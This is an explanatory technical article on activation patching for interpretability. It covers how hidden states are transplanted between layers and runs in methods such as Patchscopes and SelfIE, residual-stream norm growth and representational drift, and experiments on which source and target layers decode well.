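# Choosing Source and Target Layers and Correcting Vector Norms When Transplanting Language Model Activations

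## How a hidden state is moved from one run to another

In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run of a model into another run and observes how the output changes. For some years, researchers used the technique mainly to find the layers and word positions on which a given answer depends. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) adapted it to read states. Both insert the copied state into a prompt written to elicit a description of it, and treat the text the model generates next as a translation of the state into words.

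The translation can be accurate, vague or wrong, and this depends largely on which layer the state comes from and which layer it enters. The layers matter because of how a language model builds up its states.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, or transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

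Each block adds its output to the vector it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. They worked with toy models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward part, but large models have the same additive structure. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. A transplant moves this vector.

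In symbols, with h(ℓ) for the state after ℓ blocks:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(Norm(h(ℓ)))

F stands for the block's attention and feed-forward parts together, and Norm for a step that brings the vector to a standard size before F acts on it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the block with a single F and include Norm in it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the two parts separately. Attention adds its output first, then the feed-forward part normalises that sum and adds its own output. The short form leaves out this second normalisation. It also doesn't show that attention draws on the states at earlier positions, which is how a state inserted at one position can affect words generated after it.

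### One transplant, step by step

The standard example in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' paper is the word "CEO" in a source prompt. One might want to know what the hidden state for that word represents at a certain layer, for example whether it still represents chief executives in general or already represents a particular person. The inspection prompt is a string of repetitions, such as "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", which Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) give in a Google Research post also titled *Patchscopes*. A model trained to predict the next word continues the pattern by repeating whatever is in the question mark's position. If the hidden state is placed there, the model should output a word for what the state represents.

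The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and copy the state at "CEO" after the source layer.
2. Transform the copied vector, if there is a reason to. Often there is none and it stays as it was.
3. Run the model on the inspection prompt as far as the target layer.
4. Put the copied vector in the place of the question mark's state at that layer, and let the computation continue through the remaining layers to the output.

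Caciularu and Ghandeharioun took the hidden state of the word "It" from the fourth layer of a run on a text that begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret". When they moved that state into another run, the output was "Patchscopes", so four layers had been enough to resolve the pronoun.

Generating a description longer than one word takes several passes through the model, and Chen and colleagues repeat the insertion at every pass. In longer descriptions, later positions can also attend to the placeholder's own states, which remain in the layers below the insertion. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this interference placeholder contamination.

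Their notation covers all the choices involved. Four items identify the state, (S, i, M, ℓ): the source prompt S, the token position i, the inspected model M and the source layer ℓ. Five more fix what happens to it, (T, i\*, f, M\*, ℓ\*): the inspection prompt T, the placeholder's position i\*, the transformation f, the decoder M\* (the model that produces the description) and the target layer ℓ\*. The insertion itself is

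h̄(ℓ\*, i\*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

where h belongs to the run of M on S and h̄ to the run of M\* on T. M and M\* can be the same model, as in the "CEO" example, and f can be the identity, which changes nothing. If the two models have vectors of different sizes, f must also convert one size to the other.

Several older methods turn out to be particular settings of these nine items. The best known is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix W to an intermediate state, as if the model had stopped there:

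p = softmax(W · h(ℓ))

The logit lens decodes an intermediate state h(ℓ) the way the model decodes its own last-layer state, so it is a transplant in which ℓ\* is the last layer and f is the identity. No attention follows the insertion, so the wording of T makes no difference. Belrose and colleagues, who keep the model's final normalisation in the formula, show that the true output depends on h(ℓ) plus the sum of everything the later blocks add, and that the logit lens sets this sum to zero. The logit lens works tolerably for GPT-2 and badly for several other models. Their tuned lens keeps ℓ\* at the last layer but makes f an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) that they train separately for each source layer.

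### Replacement and addition

In the scheme so far the copied vector overwrites the placeholder's state. The alternative is to add the vector to what is already there. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, who fine-tuned language models to answer questions about inserted states, use the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's state, v is the copied state, and ‖ ‖ denotes a vector's Euclidean length, or norm. Dividing v by ‖v‖ scales it to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ then gives it the same length as h. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this norm-matched addition, after the second layer, as the standard method.

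Norm matching rescales only the inserted vector v, giving it the same length as the placeholder's state h. The sum h + v has length ‖h‖ · √(2(1 + cos θ)), where θ is the angle between h and v, so it is about 1.4 times as long as h when they are at right angles and twice as long when they point the same way. Addition also keeps the placeholder's state, with the same weight as the inserted vector, whereas replacement would remove it at that layer.

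Karvonen and colleagues used norm-matched addition to avoid a problem they found when training with replacement. The states that the insertion overwrote at the placeholder positions grew during training, 20-fold with insertion after the first block and 100,000-fold with insertion after the second. A frozen decoder cannot develop this problem because its weights do not change. Karvonen and colleagues did use replacement in their version for Claude Haiku 3.5, where they normalised the vector, multiplied it by a constant and inserted it at "layer 0".

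### Layer numbers and names

"Layer 0" means different things in different papers. Karvonen and colleagues count blocks from zero, so their layer 0 is the output of the first block and their layer 1 is the output of the second. *SelfIE* and *When Chain-of-Thought Fails* use index 0 for the token embedding, before any block has run, and number the blocks from 1. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also number layers from 1. In the interactive introduction to their method, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), one appendix labels the first block's output 0 and the next numbers layers from 1 to L.

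Copying a state by one index and inserting it by another can accidentally move it by one layer. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the list of hidden states that a model returns starts with the embedding and then has one entry per layer. Entry 1 is therefore the output of the block that the same library stores under index 0. This shift may do little harm in the middle of a deep model, but it can matter near the bottom, where many of these methods insert states. For a decoder built on Llama-3.3-70B, Karvonen and colleagues measured 1–11% lower performance when they inserted states one block earlier.

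Terms and notation vary between papers. One paper uses "target model" for the decoder, while another uses it for the model being inspected. *Patchscopes* marks the target layer with an asterisk, while *SelfIE* uses the asterisk for the source layer.

| | Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source layer | ℓ | ℓ\* | ℓ |
| Target layer | ℓ\* | k | "layer 1" (second block) |
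| Inspected model | source model M | the model itself | target model |
| Decoder | target model M\* | the model itself | activation oracle |
| Inspection prompt | target prompt | interpretation prompt | oracle prompt |

### What counts as a faithful decoding

The decoder is a language model, so it will write something fluent after almost any insertion. A decoding is faithful if the description reflects information in the inserted state, rather than a guess from the wording of the inspection prompt or knowledge that the decoder's later layers add. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can enrich the state. A correct answer therefore establishes only that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of that computation. The transplant does rule out further help from the source prompt, which is absent from the second run.

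*Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a decoder's learned associations override the state. They copied the state of a noun from a sentence that gives it an unusual colour, such as purple broccoli, and inserted it into a question that offers the unusual colour and the usual one. For the broccoli, the decoder answered "green". Faithfulness was 11.84% to 28.47% lower for nouns that a model strongly associates with one colour than for nouns with no such association. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the decoder, because the state above "broccoli" may itself encode "green" more strongly than "purple" despite the sentence, and "green" would then be a fair reading of it.

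A simpler control is to leave the activation out. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the original text and the question, with no inserted state, and it answered 64% of the factual questions correctly. A version of the model trained to decode activations also scored 64%. Patchscopes scored 38%, even though an answer counted as correct if insertion at any target layer produced it. Success on such questions therefore cannot show that a decoder used anything beyond the input text and its own general knowledge. Li and colleagues are asking for more than faithfulness, since a description that only recovers the input text may be faithful to the state and still give the researcher no new information.

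Chen and colleagues offer a test that works word by word. Their example is a state whose description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". Perhaps the state held all of that, or perhaps it held only "Mount Everest" and the model carried on from there as language models do. For each output word tᵢ they compute a relevancy score:

score(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | I, t₁…tᵢ₋₁, h) − P(tᵢ | I, t₁…tᵢ₋₁)

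A word's score is its probability given the inspection prompt I, the words generated so far t₁…tᵢ₋₁, and the inserted state h, minus its probability without h. If "tourist" is about as likely after "Mount Everest is a popular" without the inserted state, its score is near zero, and the model probably predicted it from the preceding words.

The score is good at exposing guesses from the prompt, but its formula makes it misleading in some cases. "Everest" is likely after "Mount" with or without the insertion, so it can score low even when the state clearly encodes the mountain. And if an inspection prompt asks for a country and the answer is "Nepal", the score will be high whether the state contained Nepal or only the mountain, with later layers supplying the country. Gong and colleagues use a different subtraction that comes closer to addressing the second problem. Their comparison prompt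 has the actual word, "broccoli", where the placeholder was, and they subtract a multiple of its logits from those of the patched run. This removes part of what the decoder would have output about broccoli anyway, and it improved their results by up to 33% in relative terms.

### Length and direction

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a key limitation of Patchscopes is that an inserted state can push the model's activations out of distribution, meaning outside the range of values that normally occur. A poor choice of layers can cause this through the vector's length or direction.

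A vector's length matters even though every block normalises its input. In the block equation, Norm removes the length before F acts, so the size of F's output depends little on it. But the block then adds that output to the original, unnormalised vector. An addition as long as the state, and at right angles to it, turns the state by 45 degrees. If the state is ten times as long as the addition, the turn is less than 6 degrees. A late state is usually longer than an early one, so it may pass through early layers almost unaltered, while a vector that is too short can lose its content in the first few additions.

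A vector's direction is harder to correct than its norm. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behaviour. A direction therefore has meaning only through the weights that use it, and those weights differ from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues hypothesised that the layers nonetheless share one representation, since they all add to the same stream, and that a state can therefore be inserted at a layer other than its own. Belrose and colleagues instead found signs that the distribution of hidden states changes gradually with depth, which they call representational drift. The two views are compatible for layers close together but conflict for layers far apart. If drift is the problem, rescaling the vector will not help, because that leaves its direction unchanged. An affine map, such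 as the one used in the tuned lens, can change the direction but requires some training.

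## Measurements of how hidden states change with depth

Hidden states change in both length and direction as they pass through a model. These changes affect a transplant differently, and length is easier to measure.

### How much longer states become

In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. The rate is similar across dozens of prompts and at every position except the first. If it also holds just below layer 5, the norm grows by a factor of 1.045³⁷ ≈ 5.1 over the 37 layers from layer 3 to layer 40. A state copied from layer 40 and inserted unaltered at layer 3 would then have about 5.1 times the usual norm for that layer, and a layer-3 state inserted at layer 40 would have about a fifth of the usual norm.

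Other models grow at other rates. The norm in the smallest version of GPT-2 grows faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI it falls over part of the depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, worked mainly with EleutherAI's Pythia models and found that the average norm over 10 million tokens increases across layers. Two papers from 2026, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), give figures for six models:

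| Model | Growth per layer | Growth over the layers analysed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11.1% | 4.3-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.7% | 1.5-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.6% | 4.4-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | not given | 3.1-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | not given | 8.8-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
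| Pythia | not given | 3.7-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

The per-layer growth rates are a poor basis for extrapolation. Growth of 11.1% per layer over twelve layers would lengthen a state in GPT-2 small only 3.5-fold, less than the 4.3-fold growth in the table. In Qwen3-8B-Base, growth of 32.6% per layer would account for all the growth in about five of the model's 36 layers. Finding how far a transplanted state is from the normal length requires measuring the norm at both the source and target layers.

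Hidden-state norms also differ between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports that norms in GPT-J and Pythia are 4.8 to 20.1 times as large as those in Llama, depending on the model and the layer. A vector transplanted between two models can therefore have the wrong norm even when the source and target layers are at the same relative depth.

### Why the norm grows

Some growth follows from addition alone. If a block's output u is at right angles to the state it joins, the squared lengths add:

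‖h(ℓ+1)‖² = ‖h(ℓ)‖² + ‖u(ℓ)‖²

If every block adds an output of the same length, the squared norm rises by a fixed amount per layer, so the norm grows with the square root of depth. If each output's norm is a fixed fraction r of the current norm, the norm grows exponentially, by a factor of √(1 + r²) per layer. GPT2-XL's norm growth of 4.5% per layer corresponds to an r of about 0.30.

Theoretical papers disagree about which case applies to pre-norm models, which normalise the input of each block, as in the block equation above. They usually describe growth in terms of variance, which equals the squared norm divided by the number of coordinates if the coordinates average zero. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth in variance, on the basis that the variance of each block's output stays constant. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) describes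 the growth as exponential, but its lemma only shows that growth is between linear and exponential. The proof also assumes that states and weights are independent and normally distributed, which may not hold after training. The paper's variance measurements come from a model with 130 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps.

Both patterns can occur in one large trained model, at different depths. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the ratio of the length of each layer's output to the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, as exponential growth would require. It fell sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

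It is less obvious why training would make sublayer outputs grow along with the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues point out that all sublayers' outputs have the same expected length before training, and that most training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages later layers from producing longer outputs. One explanation is that normalisation makes old features harder to cancel than to outweigh. A block receives the state only after normalisation, which removes direct information about the state's length. To delete a feature, the block would have to write its exact negative at the right length. It is much easier to write new features at a slightly greater length than the old ones, which then make up a shrinking share of the total. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues similarly that the sum of L independent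 vectors of length 1 has a length of about √L, so the next layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite it.

The weights of GPT2-XL partly support this account. The matrices that determine what attention heads write grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the feed-forward parts of layers 30 to 43 receive random vectors of the same size at every layer, their outputs also grow at the observed rate, so at least some of the growth comes from the weights. However, the random vectors produce much larger outputs than real states do, and no single feed-forward weight matrix grows at the expected rate.

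The gain γ, a learned vector that multiplies each coordinate of the state just after normalisation, can also change with depth. Training recipes often exempt it from weight decay, so it can raise a block's output without being penalised. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined the gains of 16 language models and found that those in front of the feed-forward parts mostly grow with depth and change direction gradually. They interpret this as a learned code for depth, reflected in the growth of the residual stream. The pattern is not clear in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B, or in the gains in front of the attention parts.

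Srivastava and Kanan also trained models in which the gains depend explicitly on depth. A 1.3-billion-parameter model of this kind ended with four times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model, yet it needed an estimated 3.4 times less computation to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that growth in variance is not harmful in itself, contrary to the usual view, but it doesn't establish that the gains cause the growth in existing models. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) describes training runs in which the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts grew only moderately while the stream's variance grew substantially, so the simple accumulation of these outputs probably accounts for a good part of the growth.

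### The first token and other exceptions

Averages over positions can hide a very large norm at the first token. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the norm at the first position relative to other positions in 16 models. The ratio peaks at 310 in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 in Mistral-7B, both at layer 2. The peaks are 10 to 42 in the Pythia models, 11 in Gemma-3-12B, 3.4 to 5.7 in the Qwen3.5 family and 1.5 to 2.7 in OLMo-2.

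Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these outliers arise and disappear. One or two early blocks add extreme values to a few coordinates of a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values through the middle of the model, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the extreme values appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31. They come mainly from the feed-forward part, which multiplies two projections of its input together, so an input aligned with one particular direction produces a disproportionately large output. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the outliers to the normalisation and feed-forward weights of a single layer, and finds that the affected token has much the same properties whatever the input.

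The late blocks cancel something already in the stream, which is difficult according to the explanation above. The first token is a special case because it cannot attend to any other position. Its state is nearly constant, so the weights can store the value to subtract.

A first-token state with such an outlier contains little information about the prompt, so there is little to decode when it is transplanted. It can also distort estimates of the typical norm at a layer. In a text of 100 tokens, one state with a norm 310 times that of the others raises the average norm about fourfold.

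Architecture affects both the outliers and the overall growth in norm. Gahtan and colleagues trained small models in the style of Gemma 3, which normalises both the inputs and outputs of its blocks. The first-token ratio peaked at about 1.5 with output normalisation and at 5.5 without it. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 also normalise both inputs and outputs, while OLMo 2 normalises only outputs. The original transformer normalises after the addition, which resets the length of the stream. Some designs limit growth in other ways. Sun, Song and colleagues propose dividing the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ, which slows the growth. Srivastava and Kanan describe two recent alternatives to the plain residual stream. Attention Residuals replaces the simple sum with a learned combination of earlier layers, and Hyper-Connections splits the stream into several parallel ones. A growth rate measured in GPT2-XL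 cannot be used to predict growth in any of these models.

### What a wrong length does

Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm. Leaving out the gain, and with d for the number of coordinates, Sun, Canziani and colleagues write it as

Norm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

If the state is multiplied by any positive number c, the number cancels:

Norm(c·h) = √d · c·h/(c·‖h‖) = Norm(h)

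The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and c cancels in the same way. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, which makes no practical difference here.) The next sublayer therefore receives only the direction of an inserted state, and it computes the same output u even if the state is ten times too long or too short. Later positions that attend to the inserted state in that block also receive the same information from it.

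The length comes into play when the model adds u to the unnormalised state:

c·h + u = c·(h + u/c)

If a state h is made c times too long, adding a block's output u gives ch + u, which points in the same direction as h + u/c. The error therefore has the same effect on the state's direction as making the block's output c times too small. From the next sublayer on, the state's direction and the outputs that depend on it differ from those of a correctly scaled state.

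Suppose states at the target layer normally have length 10, and each update has length 5 and is at right angles to the state and to all other updates. These lengths are made up for illustration.

| Length of the state | Turn after one update | Turn after ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (too short) | 68° | 83° |
| 10 (native) | 27° | 58° |
| 40 (too long) | 7° | 22° |

The state whose norm is too large changes direction less over ten updates than a native state does over one. The state whose norm is too small loses most of its original direction after a single update.

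Hidden states in GPT2-XL grow by 4.5% per layer, which allows a rough estimate of how far one update turns a transplanted state. If updates are at right angles to the state, this growth requires an update about 30% as long as the state, which turns a native state by about 17 degrees. A state moved from layer 40 to layer 3 is 5.1 times too long, so the first update turns it by only about 3 degrees. A state moved from layer 3 to layer 40 turns by about 57 degrees, because the first update is longer than the state itself. Real updates are not exactly at right angles, and an update that points partly along the state can produce the same growth while turning it less.

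Resistance to processing can help, because a state from a late layer inserted at an early one may pass through the lower layers almost unchanged and reach layers near its original depth, where its direction suits the weights again. Until then, however, later positions attend to a state whose direction does not suit the current layer.

A wrong vector length does no harm when no blocks follow the insertion. For example, the logit lens gives the same output for h and c·h when it includes the model's final normalisation. The derivation also depends on the architecture. In OLMo 2, the attention and feed-forward sublayers receive the residual stream without prior normalisation, so a wrong length can change their output directly.

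### How directions drift

Even a state of the right length may point in a direction that is unusual for the target layer. Belrose and colleagues based their claim of representational drift on the covariance matrices of hidden states, which describe how strongly the coordinates vary and which ones vary together. They compared these matrices between all pairs of layers in Pythia 12B, using a similarity measure that ignores differences in overall norm. Layer 4 introduces two outlier coordinates that dominate the comparison. After they removed those two, similarity declined smoothly as layers got farther apart. In the models they studied, the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer.

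In a second test, which is closer to a transplant, Belrose and colleagues applied each map of their tuned lens to layers other than the one it was trained on. Predictions became only slightly worse at nearby layers, and they worsened more where the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (Spearman correlation −0.78). Maps trained on a layer with the outlier coordinates and applied to a layer without them did worse than maps trained and applied the other way around. This suggests that a few coordinates could cause much of the mismatch when a transplant moves a state across the layer where they first appear.

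Hidden states in neighbouring deep layers are very similar. Sun, Song and colleagues measured the angle between states at different layers as a fraction of 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B, this distance falls below 0.2, or 36 degrees, after layer 18. In LLaMA2-13B, it approaches zero across the final third of the model. Lawson and colleagues subtracted the average state at each layer before comparing neighbours, so that a large component common to all states could not inflate the similarity. They found that adjacent layers were more alike in larger models.

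Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity, is of little use for judging a transplant because it does not change if one layer's states are all rotated together. Two layers can therefore score 1 even though every feature points in a different direction in each. Such a score would mean that a suitable rotation could convert one layer's states into the other's, but it does not show whether an unaltered state would work. The same limitation applies to the average CKA scores of 0.86 to 0.99 that Gahtan and colleagues report between adjacent layers.

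Hidden states may change most sharply in the earliest layers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the first layer of the residual stream as having very low cosine similarity to the others, with fairly stable similarity from layer to layer after that. The paper gives no figures, but offers this as a possible reason why inserting states after the second block works better than replacing the embedding. Csordás and colleagues provide some indirect support, finding that the first layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B is nearly at right angles to the embedding it is added to. If the output is also much longer than the embedding, adding it would turn the state by almost 90 degrees.

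### Whether the layers share a representation

These measurements are relevant to the hypothesis in *SelfIE* that residual connections give all layers a unified representation. If so, a feature has the same direction at every layer.

Low similarity between distant layers does not refute the hypothesis that layers share a representation, because similarity would fall with distance even if they shared one perfectly. Gahtan and colleagues analyse an idealised model in which every layer adds an equally large update unrelated to all the others. In the simplest version, the updates have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and the cosine similarity between the states at layers i and j (with i below j) is √(i/j). This is 0.99 for layers 39 and 40, and 0.27 for layers 3 and 40, an angle of about 74 degrees. The earlier updates keep their directions in this model, but the later state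 also includes the updates added since. The hypothesis concerns individual features, so testing it requires following them across layers.

Lawson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to measure how hidden states change with depth. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers treat these directions as the model's features. Researchers commonly train a separate autoencoder for each layer, which makes it hard to match features between layers. Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on the states of all layers. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in the layers above, since the residual stream preserves what earlier layers add to it.

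Over 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many layers. The variance of a single feature's activity across layers was 54–88% of the variance for all features together. For a single token, however, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and its variance across layers was about 1–10% of its overall variance. The same feature can therefore be active at an early layer for one token and at a late layer for another, without staying active through the layers between.

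The finding about many tokens favours the shared-representation hypothesis, because the same direction is used at several depths. The finding about single tokens suggests that a state's features change quickly with depth, so a late state inserted at an early layer may bring features that rarely occur together there. The autoencoder's design could exaggerate this change. In the main experiments it kept only the 32 strongest features of each state, so a feature can drop out because newer ones are stronger, even if its direction has not changed.

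Lawson and colleagues also repeated the analysis after using tuned-lens maps to bring the states of all layers closer to the final layer's representation. If features seemed to vanish only because their directions drift, they should have persisted after this change. They did persist somewhat more for single tokens, but the spread over many tokens shrank, and the overall results changed little. This is a limited test of the hypothesis because Belrose and colleagues trained the maps to reproduce the model's output, not to align features.

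Other findings are evidence against a representation fully shared across layers. Csordás and colleagues found that through much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, layer outputs point partly against the existing state, which they interpret as erasing features. From around the middle, the outputs strengthen the existing state. Late states have therefore lost some of what early states contained, as well as gaining new content. They also trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version, and the most accurate maps joined layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that states have properties specific to their depth that even a trained linear map does not fully remove.

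Differences in the normalisation gains have a smaller effect on how layers process the same state. In LLaMA-2 7B, Srivastava and Kanan found that about 99% of the gain's coordinates follow one common trajectory with depth. For those coordinates, moving a state to another layer mainly changes the scale of the normalised input. The remaining 1% deviate strongly, so a state with large values in those coordinates would give the next sublayer a noticeably different input.

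The best support for a shared representation across layers comes from experiments that remove layers. Deleting a layer gives the next one a state from one layer earlier than usual, which amounts to a one-layer transplant within the same prompt. Sun, Song and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from several pre-norm models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Removing many of the deep layers, particularly those beyond the 18th, made little difference, whereas removing early layers did substantial damage. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which models also tolerated swapping neighbouring layers, except near the beginning and the end. Part of this tolerance may arise because late layers make small updates, and a state that hardly changes between two layers will suit both. These experiments also move states by only one layer, far less than the 37 layers between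 layer 40 and layer 3.

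## Experiments that vary the source and target layers of an unaltered state

In 2024, two studies moved unaltered states across many layers and measured how well a model could then put them into words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested every pair of source and target layers in GPT-J, and Chen and colleagues tested a range of target layers in Llama-2-70B-Chat. Inserting states into late layers worked worse in both studies. The best source layers differed between the studies, probably because the researchers asked about different kinds of information.

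### Every pair of layers in GPT-J

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a state contains enough information to answer a question about its subject. For example, the source text mentions the United States and the inspection prompt is "The largest city in x". They replaced the state at x after the target layer with the state at "States" after the source layer, then let GPT-J write up to 20 tokens. The attempt succeeded if those tokens included "New York City". The source texts came from Wikipedia and, apart from mentioning the subject, did not have to relate to the question. The test had 1,453 examples covering 12 kinds of question, such as a fruit's colour, a country's currency and a company's chief executive.

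GPT-J has 28 layers, which makes 784 pairs of source and target layers. The success rate was highest when both layers were early or in the middle of the model, and lower when either layer was in the upper half.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain the two declines separately. They attribute the poor results from late source layers to next-token training, which makes the state at "States" increasingly represent the word that follows it in the source text. The attribute may still be in the state, but in a form that the model's remaining layers do not readily use. They attribute the decline for late target layers to placeholder contamination, because later insertion leaves x's own states in place in more layers.

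Late insertion causes another difficulty in this set-up. The placeholder, x, is the last token of the inspection prompt, so the layers below the insertion add information from "The largest city in" to the state at its position. Replacing that state discards the information. After insertion at layer 25, the model has three layers left at this position to attend to the question again and compute the answer. At the positions of later words, the model can attend to the question in the lower layers, but there the placeholder is still the letter x.

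Vector length could also explain part of the pattern, since a state from a late layer is too long for GPT-J's early layers. It can't explain all of it, because states from late layers also did badly at late targets, where they are about the right length. But inserting a state at a late layer causes problems regardless of its source, so those pairs do not isolate the effect of the source.

The choice of questions limits what the results can show about the states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-J answered correctly when given them as ordinary text. A state that contains just "United States" is then enough to produce a correct answer, because the layers after the insertion can retrieve "New York City" as they would for a written prompt. Inserting the state earlier leaves more layers to do this. The best layer combinations may therefore reflect where GPT-J retrieves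 facts as much as where its states contain them.

### When late source layers work better

States from late layers are a good source for finding the model's next-token prediction. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the last position of a text and inserted it, at the same layer, into the repetition prompt described earlier. They checked whether the output matched the token the model would have predicted for the source text. They tested 2,000 texts with Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J and Pythia 12B.

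From about layer 10 upward, the transplant matched the model's real prediction more often than the logit lens did, in all four models. It was also more accurate than a version of the tuned lens, and its gain over the other methods reached 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method did poorly, with the transplant about as accurate as the logit lens and the tuned lens slightly better.

Late insertion does little harm in this test because the answer is a single token that the model produces at the placeholder's own position, so no later position has to attend to the inserted state.

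The comparison with the logit lens is uneven, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, because an inserted state still passes through all the layers that the logit lens skips. For a state inserted at layer 18, for example, the result shows that the rest of the model can complete the prediction without the source text, but not that the prediction is already complete at that layer. The tuned lens in this comparison may also be weaker than the original, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted theirs to reproduce last-layer states, while Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the model's output.

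Chen and colleagues found that later source layers work better for a different kind of question. They used TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each of their 3,400 test examples describes a series of actions and objects, and the question is which of two conditions an object is in at the end. They copied the state at the object's last mention from different layers of Llama-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers, and inserted it at layer 3. Accuracy rose with the source layer and stayed between 60% and 80%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

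The two tasks differ in how much the model must infer from the source text. A country's currency follows from the country's name, so the state may contain the necessary information after a few layers. An object's condition depends on events described earlier in the game. The model needs more layers to bring that information to the object's last mention, so a later source layer can contain information that an earlier one lacks.

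The TextWorld result also suggests that a transplant can work even when the state's norm is too large for the target layer. Late states gave the best results when transplanted into layer 3, although their norms were much too large for that layer if norms in Llama-2-70B-Chat grow with depth, as they do in most models measured so far.

More recent work supports both findings about source layers. Li and colleagues used some of the same attribute questions as Ghandeharioun and colleagues. In early experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, they found that accuracy was worse when they averaged over all source layers than over layers 1 to 15, but they give no figures. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained decoders to recover the gist and details of a text from its activations at six source layers each in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Early layers were substantially harder to decode than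 middle and late ones. This is consistent with Ghandeharioun and colleagues' suggestion that late states still contain much of the information but an untrained decoder cannot easily use it. However, recovering a text is a different task from naming an attribute.

Failure to decode an early state does not prove that the information is missing. *Superscopes* (2025) gives an example in which amplifying a state before insertion made it readable two layers earlier than with Patchscopes.

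### Placeholder contamination

The placeholder's influence is easiest to see in longer descriptions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked Vicuna 13B to describe the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from the PopQA question dataset. The source prompt was just the subject's name. The inspection prompt listed Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each followed by a colon and a short description, and ended with the placeholder x. For each of the first ten layers, the researchers took the state at the last token of the name and inserted it at the same layer in the inspection prompt.

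They scored each description by its overlap with Wikipedia's. The scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. Rare subjects scored lower than popular ones throughout.

The rise reflects the last token of a name gradually accumulating information from the tokens before it. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B described a country at layers 1 to 3, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself at layer 6.

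The name "Paris Hilton" shows both the rise and the decline. Its last token is "ton", and at layer 1 the model described a type of pasta, apparently rigatoni. At layers 2 to 4 it described the Hilton hotel company, and at layers 5 and 6 a "Socialite and television personality". The model then began to describe the letter x, giving "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7 and "x is a placeholder" by layer 10.

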